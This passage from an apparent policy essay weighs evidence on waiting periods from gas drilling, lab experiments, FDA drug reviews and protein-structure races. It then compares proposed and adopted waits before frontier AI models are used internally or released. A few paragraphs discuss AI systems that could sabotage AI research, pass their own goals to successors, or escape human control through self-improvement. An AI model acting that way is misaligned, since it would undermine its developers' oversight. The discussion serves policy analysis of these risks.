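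Firms can respond correctly to *changes* in uncertainty without waiting long enough overall. In *Real Option Exercise*, Décaire, Gilje and Taillard (2017) directly examined how long firms wait, using natural gas wells in the Arkoma Woodford shale in Oklahoma between 2005 and 2015. Once a firm has one producing well on a square mile of land, it may add more there for as long as the first keeps producing, which is usually at least 20 years. They observed 819 such opportunities, including the 513 that firms had not yet used.

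The firms that drilled had waited 22 months on average, although they could have waited 240. When they drilled, an additional project was worth $1.25 million more than it cost, while keeping the opportunity open would have been worth $2.60 million. The firms therefore made money but gave up about half of what they could have had. Under other reasonable assumptions, they gave up between about a third and three-quarters.

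The average of 22 months understates how long firms waited, because it covers only the opportunities they had used by 2015. More than 60 per cent of all the opportunities were still open then, and those waits were still getting longer. The comparison of values doesn't have this problem, but it depends on the researchers' assumptions about costs and future prices.

These firms did respond to news in the direction the theory predicts. A typical rise in the volatility of gas prices made drilling 28.5 per cent less likely in a given period, and a price rise of $1 made it 11 per cent more likely. So they seem to have followed a trigger rather than a fixed date, but set it too low. They tended to drill when a project's expected yearly return reached about 18 per cent, which resembles the hurdle rates that McDonald describes. This trigger captured less of the option value than such rules often did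 in McDonald's cases, perhaps because gas prices are so volatile and the opportunities last so long.

Each time a competitor drilled on adjacent land, a firm became 29.8 per cent more likely to drill on its own land. The two firms might have had equally good rock, or a new technique might have reached both at once, so Décaire and colleagues removed the part of competitors' drilling that location and date could explain. They still found an effect.

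Preemption can't be the reason, because shale gas is trapped in dense rock and a neighbour can't drain it. Décaire and colleagues suggest two other explanations. A competitor's decision to drill may be good news about the local gas, in which case a firm is right to move sooner. This would fit the offshore leases, where firms waited for news from their neighbours and then acted on it. Alternatively, managers may drill to show shareholders and lenders that their land is as good as the land next door.

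If the second explanation is right, and managers hurry partly because investors compare them with their rivals, then AI developers may keep hurrying even when being first brings little extra profit. A waiting period that bound every developer would at least let all of their managers give investors the same reason for waiting. The gas data don't show how much of the effect comes from learning and how much from managers' concern about how they look to investors.

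These results are compatible with Kellogg's. According to Décaire and colleagues, Kellogg studied oil fields with a single operator, so those firms had no neighbours to watch or be compared with.

### Waiting in the laboratory

In *Learning to Wait* (2009), Oprea, Friedman and Anderson ran an experiment on when people choose to invest. Because they set the costs and the odds, they knew exactly what each participant could gain by waiting. Participants faced a version of McDonald and Siegel's problem in which the opportunity to invest could disappear at any moment.

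When the best threshold was only slightly above the cost, participants invested at close to the right value on average. When the best threshold was higher, they invested too early, as the gas firms seem to have done. But they waited longer in the versions where waiting was worth more, and with practice they came close to the best policy.

People can therefore learn to wait if they face the same decision many times and see the results quickly. A newspaper that buys a press once in 30 years can't learn this way. An AI developer decides about a new model several times a year, so it gets more practice, but it may not find out for a long time whether a decision was a mistake.

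The same three researchers then added competition in *Preemption Games* (2010). Several participants, each with a private cost, watched the same opportunity, and whoever invested first took all of it. Competition drastically lowered the value at which they invested. It also made them much less sensitive to the conditions that determine how long it is worth waiting. They hardly adjusted to changes in volatility, whereas participants without rivals did.

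This effect is far stronger than the one Schmidt-Dengler found among hospitals, probably in part because anyone who came second in the experiment got nothing. If AI developers expect a short lead in research to become permanent, their situation is closer to that of the experiment's participants than to that of the hospitals.

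## What deadlines and races have done to safety and quality

Oil and gas companies that drill too early lose mostly their own money, but when a drug regulator or a research group hurries, much of the harm falls on patients and other scientists. Some of the most relevant evidence on how deadlines and races affect safety and quality comes from medicine and from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

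### Deadlines for drug reviewers

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing applications to sell new drugs. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay fees that let the agency hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA had to finish nine out of ten reviews on time. The limit was 12 months for a standard drug, shortened after 1997 to 10 months, and six months for a "priority" drug, one that improves significantly on existing treatments or treats a disease with no satisfactory treatment.

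The FDA's average drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008). The agency was not legally required to meet its review-time targets, but it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed them.

Unlike the 30-day rule for drug trials, this deadline doesn't grant permission automatically, so if the FDA is late, the company keeps waiting. The deadline therefore puts pressure on the regulator, whereas a waiting rule for AI models would hold back the developer. In both cases, somebody is trying to finish a safety check by a known date.

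Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined when the FDA approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. After the law, a priority drug still under review in its sixth month was about 17 times as likely to win approval that month as a similar drug had been before the law. In the fourth month it was only about twice as likely, and in the eighth about 1.5 times. (Carpenter and colleagues describe this as an eightfold rise between the fourth month and the sixth. But their figures for before and after the law are reciprocals of each other, so each must compare the same month in the two periods.)

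For standard drugs, the increase was largest in the twelfth month when the deadline was 12 months, and in the tenth month after the deadline became 10 months.

### Whether the rush made drugs less safe

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted some of them, said the agency's records also contained errors, and published new figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* (2008) reported that 88 drugs approved near the deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15 per cent chance of a severe safety problem. Carpenter said the original conclusion still held.

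The 2012 study compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with all the others in a sample of 337. The odds that the FDA later added a boxed warning, its most serious label warning, were 3.3 times as high for the near-deadline drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. These estimates are very imprecise because few drugs leave the market. Their standard errors imply a range of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

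Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from rushing the end of the review, when reviewers settle the label's wording and consult outside experts. In a 2003 survey by a government inspector, FDA staff worried about having too little time for this work. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. Even if the FDA was right to approve a drug, a rushed label can hurt patients, for example by leaving out a dangerous interaction.

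Incentives also favour speed because a late decision is obvious at once, while a safety problem may take years to appear, and even then people may not connect it with the rush.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the finding in *Time Enough for Safety*. After correcting what they call clear errors in the data and adding control variables, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was one of the FDA officials who had objected to the 2008 study.

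Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This is limited evidence that the law's deadline did no harm, because the law also paid for more reviewers. The extra staff could have made most reviews better while the deadline made some worse.

Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) found in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* that, apart from an existing boxed warning or priority status, little of the easily measured information in a drug application predicted later safety problems. Reviewers won't find a danger by spending another month on an application that doesn't reveal it.

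The deadline clearly affected the timing of FDA drug approvals. Its effect on safety is much less certain, partly because drugs approved near the deadline may differ from the rest in ways that no data set records. For instance, the FDA may finish reviewing easy cases early.

### The December rush

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar rush before dates that have no legal force. Of more than 8,000 drug approvals they collected from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, almost 19 per cent came in December, compared with an average of about 7 per cent a month for the rest of the year. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

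No formal target explains this pattern. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, and its review clock starts on a different day for each drug. Cohen and colleagues think regulators want to finish pending work before a holiday or a new year.

Drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reported adverse effects than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The difference was greater in years when December had a larger share of the year's approvals. In the American data, a share 9 percentage points higher went with about 10 per cent more reports per December drug.

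Companies might have timed their weaker applications to reach a busy regulator. To test this, Cohen and colleagues worked out which American drugs were due a decision in December, based on when the companies applied. Those drugs had no more adverse effects than others, so the problem seems to come from the December decision rather than from the applications. Drugs approved in December were also no more novel than others, and the link between December approval and adverse effects held in the American data after adjusting for how widely each drug was used.

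Adverse-event reports are a crude measure, since a patient may fall ill for reasons unrelated to the drug, but Cohen and colleagues use them to make a rough estimate of deaths. American and European regulators approve about 77 drugs each December, and other drugs have about 1,200 reports each. If the December drugs have 20 per cent more, that comes to about 18,500 extra reports a year. About 7.6 per cent of American reports involve a death, which gives 1,400 deaths. The estimate assumes that rushed review caused every death in the extra reports, and it leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

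One proposed remedy is a fixed wait. Drugs approved during a rush would go into a "holding tank" before sale. The wait would help because reviewers would re-examine the drugs after the rush had passed, perhaps in early January.

A drug reviewer in a hurry still has to actively approve the drug. Haste could do more damage under a rule that grants permission automatically at the deadline, because any fault the checker hasn't reached by then gets through.

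### How much testing is worth the delay

A regulator can also require evidence and let the wait last as long as the evidence takes to gather. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied this for coronary stents, mesh tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. American rules required more testing than European ones before a company could sell a stent. Grennan and Town used this difference to estimate what buyers learned from the tests, then built a model of supply and demand to find how much testing would be best.

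*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* measured the benefit as total surplus, which combines what users gain beyond the price with what the makers earn. It couldn't distinguish the American testing requirement from the best possible one, but found that Europe would have gained from more testing. The 2015 working paper version put Europe's possible gain at 20 per cent. It also found that, without any information from required tests, the risk would shut down the market.

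Stent makers also benefit from the testing requirement, because it gives buyers a reason to trust a new product. An AI developer that wants to use its own model in-house doesn't have to persuade an outside buyer, so it may see less value in such tests.

An example with invented numbers shows what too little and too much testing cost. A new device will become obsolete in 60 months. It has an 80 per cent chance of being good, in which case it brings a benefit of 1 for every month on sale. Otherwise it is faulty and will do harm of 100 in total if it reaches the market. Testing never rejects a good device, and the chance that it has still missed a fault after T months is e^(−0.1T). Testing for T months before sale is then worth

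0.8 × (60 − T) − 20e^(−0.1T)

| Months of testing | Expected value | Chance that a faulty device reaches the market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.0 | 100 per cent |
| 3 | 30.8 | 74 per cent |
| 9 | 32.7 | 41 per cent |
| 18 | 30.3 | 17 per cent |
| 24 | 27.0 | 9 per cent |

Testing for about nine months is best, even though it misses 41 per cent of faulty devices. Two years of testing is worse than none, because patients lose so much of the device's useful life. A nine-month wait without tests would be worth only about 21, less than selling the device at once, because it would delay the device without providing any information.

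Grennan and Town also found that "post-market surveillance", or monitoring a product after it goes on sale, could increase the surplus further. If surveillance in the example finds faults early enough to halve the harm, the best testing period falls from nine months to about two, and its value rises to about 38. A regulator that can detect trouble quickly and withdraw the product therefore needs a much shorter wait, although withdrawal helps less when the harm can't be undone.

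Stent rules allow sales once certain conditions are met, rather than after a fixed wait. Grennan and Town's results support spending time on testing, but not making a firm wait after its tests are complete.

### Waiting seven years to take a new drug

Public Citizen, an American consumer group, advises patients to wait at least seven years before taking most new drugs. This is the closest of the medical examples to a wait-then-commit rule. *The seven year rule for safer prescribing* makes an exception for breakthrough drugs, whose benefits may be too great to postpone.

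The group used to advise waiting five years. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *New Research Results on Safety of Newly Approved Drugs* (2002) explains that the group lengthened the wait after its researchers and Harvard Medical School physicians published a study in May 2002 of when the FDA added boxed warnings to drugs or removed them from the market. Half of these changes came within seven years of a drug's introduction, as did 15 of the 16 withdrawals.

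A seven-year wait therefore avoids nearly all the drugs that turn out to be too dangerous to sell, but many warnings come after it. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026) reports that the same study estimated a new drug's chance of a boxed warning or a withdrawal within 25 years at 20 per cent. By these figures, very roughly one in ten of the drugs that patients took after the wait would still get a new warning.

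Newer studies suggest that many safety problems are discovered sooner, although these studies also count less serious safety announcements. Yale researchers found that 71 of the 222 drugs the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 had a major safety problem after approval. These problems took a median of 4.2 years to emerge, according to KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals*.

*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 560 drugs approved between 2001 and 2019. By the end of 2024, the FDA had taken safety action on 130 of them, and its first action came within five years for 91 of these. The true proportion of early actions is probably lower, because the newest drugs had been on sale for only about five years.

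In 2007, Congress gave the FDA more power to monitor drugs already on the market. Among drugs with a safety action in their first five years, the median time to that action then fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. Doernberg and colleagues found no significant change in timing across all drugs, so the law may not have been the cause. But if regulators now find problems faster, a waiting period based on the 2002 figures may be longer than necessary.

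The best waiting period also differs between kinds of drugs. The FDA's "accelerated approval" lets some drugs onto the market on early evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (2026) found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved this way later had a safety action, after a median of only 2.2 years. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* (2025) examined another group of 37 cancer drugs and found that the average label had about five warnings at approval and 8.5 after ten years. New warnings kept appearing throughout the ten years, with no clear date after which the danger had ended.

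Patients who wait to take a new drug benefit from what doctors learn from earlier patients. Most of the main trials behind drug approvals include fewer than 1,000 people and last no more than six months, according to the Yale researchers. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 1,000 people has less than a 10 per cent chance of turning up even one case. Once 100,000 people have taken it, doctors can expect about ten cases.

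If everyone waited seven years, almost nobody would find a rare side effect before the wait ended. Software cooldowns would have the same weakness if no security companies scanned new packages. How much a wait reveals about a rare danger depends on how many people use the product during that time. For an AI model, it depends on how many varied tasks testers give it, so 60 days with a handful of testers may reveal less than a week with thousands.

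Public Citizen's advice is also easier to follow than a rule among rivals would be, because a patient who waits to take a new blood-pressure drug loses nothing when a neighbour takes it. The figures cover only when warnings appear, so they can't be used to tell whether patients who follow the advice end up healthier. Some of those patients will have gone without a better treatment for years.

### A race without a clock

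The first scientist to publish a protein's structure gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied how this affects the quality of the work, using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that began in 1971.

The archive suits the question unusually well. It includes standard measures of quality, such as how sharp the picture of the molecule is and how well the proposed structure fits the data. As Clancy explains in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, scientists also report when they took their sample to a synchrotron, a machine that produces powerful X-rays. Hill and Stein could therefore see which teams were working on the same protein.

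Scientists have a reason to hurry, but those who finish second still get substantial credit. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein examined what happens to teams that lose a race. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that second-place projects were nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top journal and received 21 per cent fewer citations. If two papers reported the same structure, the first would get about 56 per cent of their combined citations.

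That is close to the 55 per cent market share that was enough to cause a damaging rush in Qi's model of AI releases. The comparison is loose because scientists care about more than citations, but Hill and Stein's evidence supports the general prediction that a moderate reward for coming first can lower quality.

Hill and Stein found that the most promising proteins attracted more competition, and that scientists finished these structures faster but with worse results. They started from each protein's *potential*, meaning how important its structure looked before anyone had solved it. Simply comparing crowded projects with uncrowded ones would be misleading, because scientists might crowd into easy projects.

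Two findings count against the explanation that important proteins had worse structures simply because they were harder to work on. Scientists finished these projects sooner, although harder projects should take longer. Hill and Stein also found that quality fell less on important proteins among scientists whose jobs made them care less about publishing and being first, as one would expect if the race was responsible. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the quality of their work should have fallen just as much as other scientists' did.

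The two groups of scientists could differ in equipment or experience, so this comparison leaves some doubt. But it is stronger evidence about rivalry than the drug studies are about deadlines, because it includes people who did similar work with less reason to race.

Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality protein structures produced since 1971 would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. This damage is mostly repairable because another team can measure the protein again, but a developer that rushes to use an unsafe model for AI research may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

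No rule set a date in this race, so the results show how strongly rivalry can reduce care, but not how the same scientists would have behaved under a required wait.

### Time to learn and a date that forces a decision

A waiting rule can affect safety in two ways. It can give people *learning time*, when they can find faults before anyone relies on the technology. This should help if they use the time to gather evidence. The rule can also create a *forced decision*, when somebody has to decide by a set date whether or not the check is complete, and may approve the technology before the check is finished.

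| Case | Earliest date to go ahead | Date that forces a decision | Source of new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug review | When the FDA approves | 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs | Mostly the company's application |
| Stent testing | When the required tests are complete | None | Tests before sale |
| Seven-year advice | Seven years after release | None | Other patients |
| Protein race | None | None, but a rival may publish at any time | The team's own work |
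| US merger and drug-trial rules | 30 days after filing | 30 days, for the agency | The filing and the agency's questions |

Suppose the safety check on a new AI model takes between 20 and 100 days, with every length equally likely. A rule that forbids use before day 60 gives the developer time to finish half of all checks. The developer can continue the other half past day 60, because the rule doesn't require it to start using the model then. If an outside agency instead has to object by day 60 or lose its chance, it must decide before the check is complete in half of all cases.

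If checkers work at the same speed whatever the limit, a 90-day limit would leave only one check in eight unfinished. But the drug data suggest that their speed depends on the limit. When the FDA's deadline for standard drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the rush of approvals moved with it. Checkers might therefore use some of the extra 30 days to start later instead of checking more thoroughly.

Rivals can also turn the earliest permitted date into a deadline. If every competitor may start using its new model on day 60, a developer with ten days of testing left on that day has a strong reason to stop testing.

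A rule can preserve time for learning while reducing the pressure to decide by a deadline. It can let the checker extend the wait, as a second request does for mergers, or require an actual decision, as the new-chemicals law does. Either approach needs a checker with the authority to say that the evidence is incomplete, and competitors can no longer count on a common date.

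## The waiting periods proposed and adopted for frontier AI

Amodei's proposed law would let a qualified agency substantially lengthen an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. This wait is one of several proposed or adopted for frontier AI in 2026. Most restrict what a developer may do with a new model inside the company, while others delay the model's training or release.

An earlier and much broader proposal came in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, called for a six-month halt to AI development. According to *What's Happening Now*, Elon Musk signed the call, but development hardly slowed. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. A waiting period on internal use would still let developers train new models.

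### The fear that AI research will speed itself up

*Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI models to build better AI models. Amodei describes it as a spectrum. Developers have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data, which is at one end. At the other, a model might build its successor, which would build another, without any human taking part or understanding what had changed. Amodei thinks AI may be capable of this soon and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it.

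The main concern, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, is that people might lose control of AI systems that can build their own successors. This concern is now near-term. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said, weeks before Amodei's essay, that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The day before the essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

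Faster research also leaves less time for safety work. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. The waiting period is meant to do this by slowing each round of self-improvement. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's comparison with a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If every model had to wait 60 days before helping to build the next one, there could be at most about six rounds a year, compared with 26 for a 14-day wait.

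But the waiting period would not forbid full self-improvement. Once a model had waited 60 days, it could do all the research on its successor. The waiting period depends on a model's age, not on how much of the work it does, although Amodei presents it as a way to separate routine help from full self-improvement. A developer could obey it while removing people from the process altogether, which a rule against unsupervised research would forbid.

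### The proposed 60 to 90 days

In Amodei's wording, which Lifland quotes, the proposed rule would apply to a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities". During the wait, nobody could use that model to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models. The ban would not cover safety research that doesn't enhance capabilities. The wording does not mention customers, so it is unclear whether another company could buy access to the model during the wait and use it for AI research.

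The passage also does not specify what the new model must be significantly better than, which could determine how often the rule applies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the law requires a wait only after a gain of 10 points on some test. A developer could release three models in a row, each 4 points better than the last. If the law compared each model with its predecessor, none would have to wait, even though the third would be 12 points better than the model the developer started with.

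The passage also doesn't specify when the waiting period starts. Gould and Bostock interpret it as starting after training, so it would not cover any use of snapshots taken before training ends.

Amodei would add other checks to the wait. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. The government could also block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Under this wait-then-commit rule, the developer could go ahead after 60 days unless the agency had lengthened the wait or the government had stepped in, so the authorities would bear the burden of acting in time.

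A separate principle in the same essay would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei prefers this to limits on the computing power companies spend on AI research, because it rewards them for making their technology safer. Lifland prefers the limits on computing power, since regulators can't yet measure risk reliably. They disagree less about the waiting period, which Lifland thinks is promising but too short.

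The rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. They would also set a federal minimum. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, so a state might be able to require a longer wait.

### Anthropic's own 14 days

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait without a law requiring it. When it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it waits 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Parekh notes that safety and security work can start immediately. After the 14 days, capability research can begin without any further decision.

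Amodei calls the wait an experiment, and Constantin reports that it may grow longer. Anthropic could also shorten or drop it. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, already has evaluators inside Anthropic, as do SecureBio and Accenture. They might notice if Anthropic broke its own rule, but they cannot fine it.

Which models the waiting period covers depends on what "advances the frontier" means. If the frontier is the best models anywhere, a company that had fallen behind could train a model far better than its previous one and use it immediately. If the frontier is the company's own best model, the waiting period would apply to every major new model.

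Lifland values the 14 days partly as practice for a longer wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) harshly criticizes the length and objects that Anthropic will adopt the 60 to 90 days only if its competitors must too. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

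### A nine-month lag

The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, suggests a much longer deployment lag in *How to pace the US frontier*, tentatively set at nine months. Under its proposal, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research. On 1 December 2026, for example, researchers could have used only models that finished training by 1 March.

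One purpose of the waiting period is to delay the use in AI research of models that could sabotage the research or give the next model their own goals. This worry is more specific than Amodei's concern about speed, and it helps explain the length of the wait, since a model two months old may be almost as capable of sabotage as the newest one.

The AI Futures Project also likes that the lag has the greatest effect when progress is fastest. A nine-month-old model is nearly as useful as a new one if models improve slowly, but it is far behind the frontier if they improve very quickly. People who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid therefore have less reason to oppose the rule, because they should expect it to hinder researchers little.

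The AI Futures Project would prefer the rule to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would give up these exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. It also suggests a way to allow safety research without requiring auditors to distinguish it from other work. Each company would set aside a minimum share of its computing power for safety research and publish the results and most of the code. It could do no AI safety research with the rest. A company that used the reserved share to improve its models' capabilities would be paying for work that its competitors could use.

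The AI Futures Project does not consider the lag the ideal rule. A developer that caught a model trying to pass on its own goals should stop using that model, however old it was, which a rule about age would not require. The Project would prefer to limit the total risk that each company may create, as judged by outside assessors. But assessors might be wrong, companies would press them for favourable answers, and a hostile government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. A fixed lag is cruder but less vulnerable to these problems.

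### A clock that starts with a fingerprint

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, posting as annawang, 2026) proposes a wait meant mainly to give developers time to test. The design avoids having to decide when training has ended. During training, the developer regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a snapshot of the model's weights (the numbers it has learned). It then sends an auditor a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from those exact weights. The wait starts when the developer files the hash, and until it ends the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing.

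This ban is wider than Amodei's because it covers all internal uses, not only AI research. An untested model that manages the company's servers could do damage without improving any future model.

The wait would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90. Wang expects it will need to grow because some problems with more capable models are hard to find in a short test, such as those that appear when many copies work together or when a model works on a long task. A 60-day test is still short for a model that will work for months, but it is more likely than a 10-day test to reveal these problems.

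Training can continue during the wait. Suppose the wait is 30 days and the developer submits a checkpoint every ten days. After the first month, staff can always use a checkpoint that is between 30 and 40 days old while a better version is still in training. Wang considered making the wait block further training too, but thinks developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Improvements in training methods would also accumulate during the pause, and the jump to the next model might be larger and more dangerous.

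Wang's rule for deciding which models have to wait would prevent a developer from avoiding the wait through a series of small improvements, because it compares each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait. In the earlier example, the third model would be 12 points better than that model and would have to wait. Once any checkpoint crosses the threshold, the rule covers its whole model family. A developer that wrongly said its model was below the threshold would face a penalty. Models below a minimum level of capability would be exempt.

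In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint to deal with a specific incident, for example if a model was already causing damage and the developer had just trained one that could stop it. The body that set the rule would then have to confirm or revoke the permission within a fixed time. Ordinary repairs would still have to wait, because any change to the weights produces a different hash. Software cooldowns have the same drawback when they delay a fix along with other updates.

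### The delay in training Anthropic's next model

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the *pretraining* of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic plans to use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. No safety or security incident caused the delay.

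Press accounts disagree about what Anthropic delayed. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported a delay to training, as did Constantin. Nolan (2026) used the headline *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and Johnson described a six-week delay to a public release. The essay supports the reports of a training delay. It also mentions a pause in releases and a limit on internal use, in passages that Johnson quotes, but these are separate decisions with no six-week term.

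Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. It also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and limited its use while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring. Both holds last until Anthropic judges its safeguards good enough. The pretraining delay has a minimum length, and Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

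Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But while pretraining is delayed, Anthropic's staff can still use its existing models to find better training methods, then apply them in January. Wang worries about this accumulation, and it is one reason Lifland expects the delay to hold back dangerous capabilities by only a few days. The case for the delay depends mainly on whether Anthropic can make the weights safer from theft and the model better aligned by then.

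### Waits before release

In June 2026, an American executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government access a week before release would comply. The order therefore doesn't set a fixed waiting period of the kind that Amodei or Wang proposes.

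The government has sometimes had more control than the order suggests. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis concludes that the United States now has, in effect, a licensing system. The 19-day withdrawal was a case-by-case decision, and competitors had no fixed date to plan around. It is hard to tell how officials make such decisions. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the AI testing framework in early November.

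The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, of testing as appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. miclchen quotes the passage in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR also had four weeks between its first access to OpenAI's GPT-5 and the model's release in August 2025, and spent about three of them on active evaluation.

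Anthropic's 14-day wait contains ten business days, half the European minimum. Wang's initial ten-day wait would contain at most eight. Testers can start earlier on unfinished checkpoints, but the final version may behave differently. A 60-day wait would leave time for a four-week evaluation and another month for repairs and further tests.

### Whether the public gets a model first

Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available in-house for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Delaying release can lengthen this period of private use, so AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back a release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Its examples are Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from the public for more than four months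 and the export controls on Claude Fable.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes letting companies use only publicly released models for their own AI research. Brinton thinks the gap between internal and public models makes AI progress less transparent and needlessly intensifies the race. Between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by an average of about 5 points on a capability index, or 5.4 points after allowing for the period when Fable was unavailable. These figures support the warning about release delays, but they cover only one company.

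The waiting period under Brinton's rule has no fixed length. A developer that released a model on the day it finished training could use it for research immediately. Brinton accepts that the rule would not slow progress enough by itself, but argues that it is clear, would leave companies' revenue largely intact and would let the United States keep its lead over China.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Length | What the developer may not do | Exceptions | Who checks | How it ends |
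|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | Probably the end of training | 60 to 90 days at first | Use a much more capable model to improve later ones | Work that does not improve capabilities | Evaluators inside the company and an agency | Automatically, unless the agency extends it |
| Anthropic's own wait | The end of training | 14 days | Use a frontier-advancing model to improve later ones | Safety and security work | Anthropic | Automatically |
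| AI Futures Project's lag | The end of training | About nine months | Use the model for AI research | Ideally testing, monitoring and safety research | Outside auditors | Automatically |
| Wang's design | Filing of a hash | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Use the checkpoint internally | Safety testing, further training and emergencies | An auditor | Once the minimum testing time has passed |
| Brinton's rule | No clock | Until release | Use an unreleased model for AI research | Released models | Release is public, but internal use is not | On public release |
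| Anthropic's pretraining delay | The planned start in November 2026 | At least six weeks | Begin pretraining | Other research | Anthropic | In January, if Anthropic is satisfied |
| Anthropic's pause on releases | Anthropic's decision | No set length | Release new frontier models generally | Internal use | Anthropic | When its misuse classifiers improve |
| US order of June 2026 | Government access to the model | Up to 30 days | Nothing, by the order's terms | Taking part is voluntary | The federal government | On release |

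A long enough wait on internal use can also lead developers to release a model to the public before using it themselves, even if no rule requires that order. Under a nine-month wait, most developers would probably sell a model for months before using it for research, which the AI Futures Project thinks would give society more time to respond. A 60-day wait would have this effect only for models released within 60 days of training. If a developer released a model six weeks after training, the public would have it 18 days before the developer could use it for AI research. But if release took six months, as it did for GPT-4, the developer could use the model privately for about four months before the public had it. With a 14-day wait, the developer would nearly always be able to use the model before the public.

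Brinton's rule would guarantee that the public gets each new model first, but it would give developers a new reason to release early. At present, a developer that has not finished the classifiers that stop criminals from misusing its model can delay the release and still use the model for research, as Anthropic has done. Under Brinton's rule, it would have to do its research without the new model while it improved the classifiers. The rule also treats two different dangers as one. A model that would help a stranger plan a cyberattack may be fairly safe for the developer's own staff to use, while a model that secretly sabotages AI research might not harm customers.

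## What a waiting period buys in AI development

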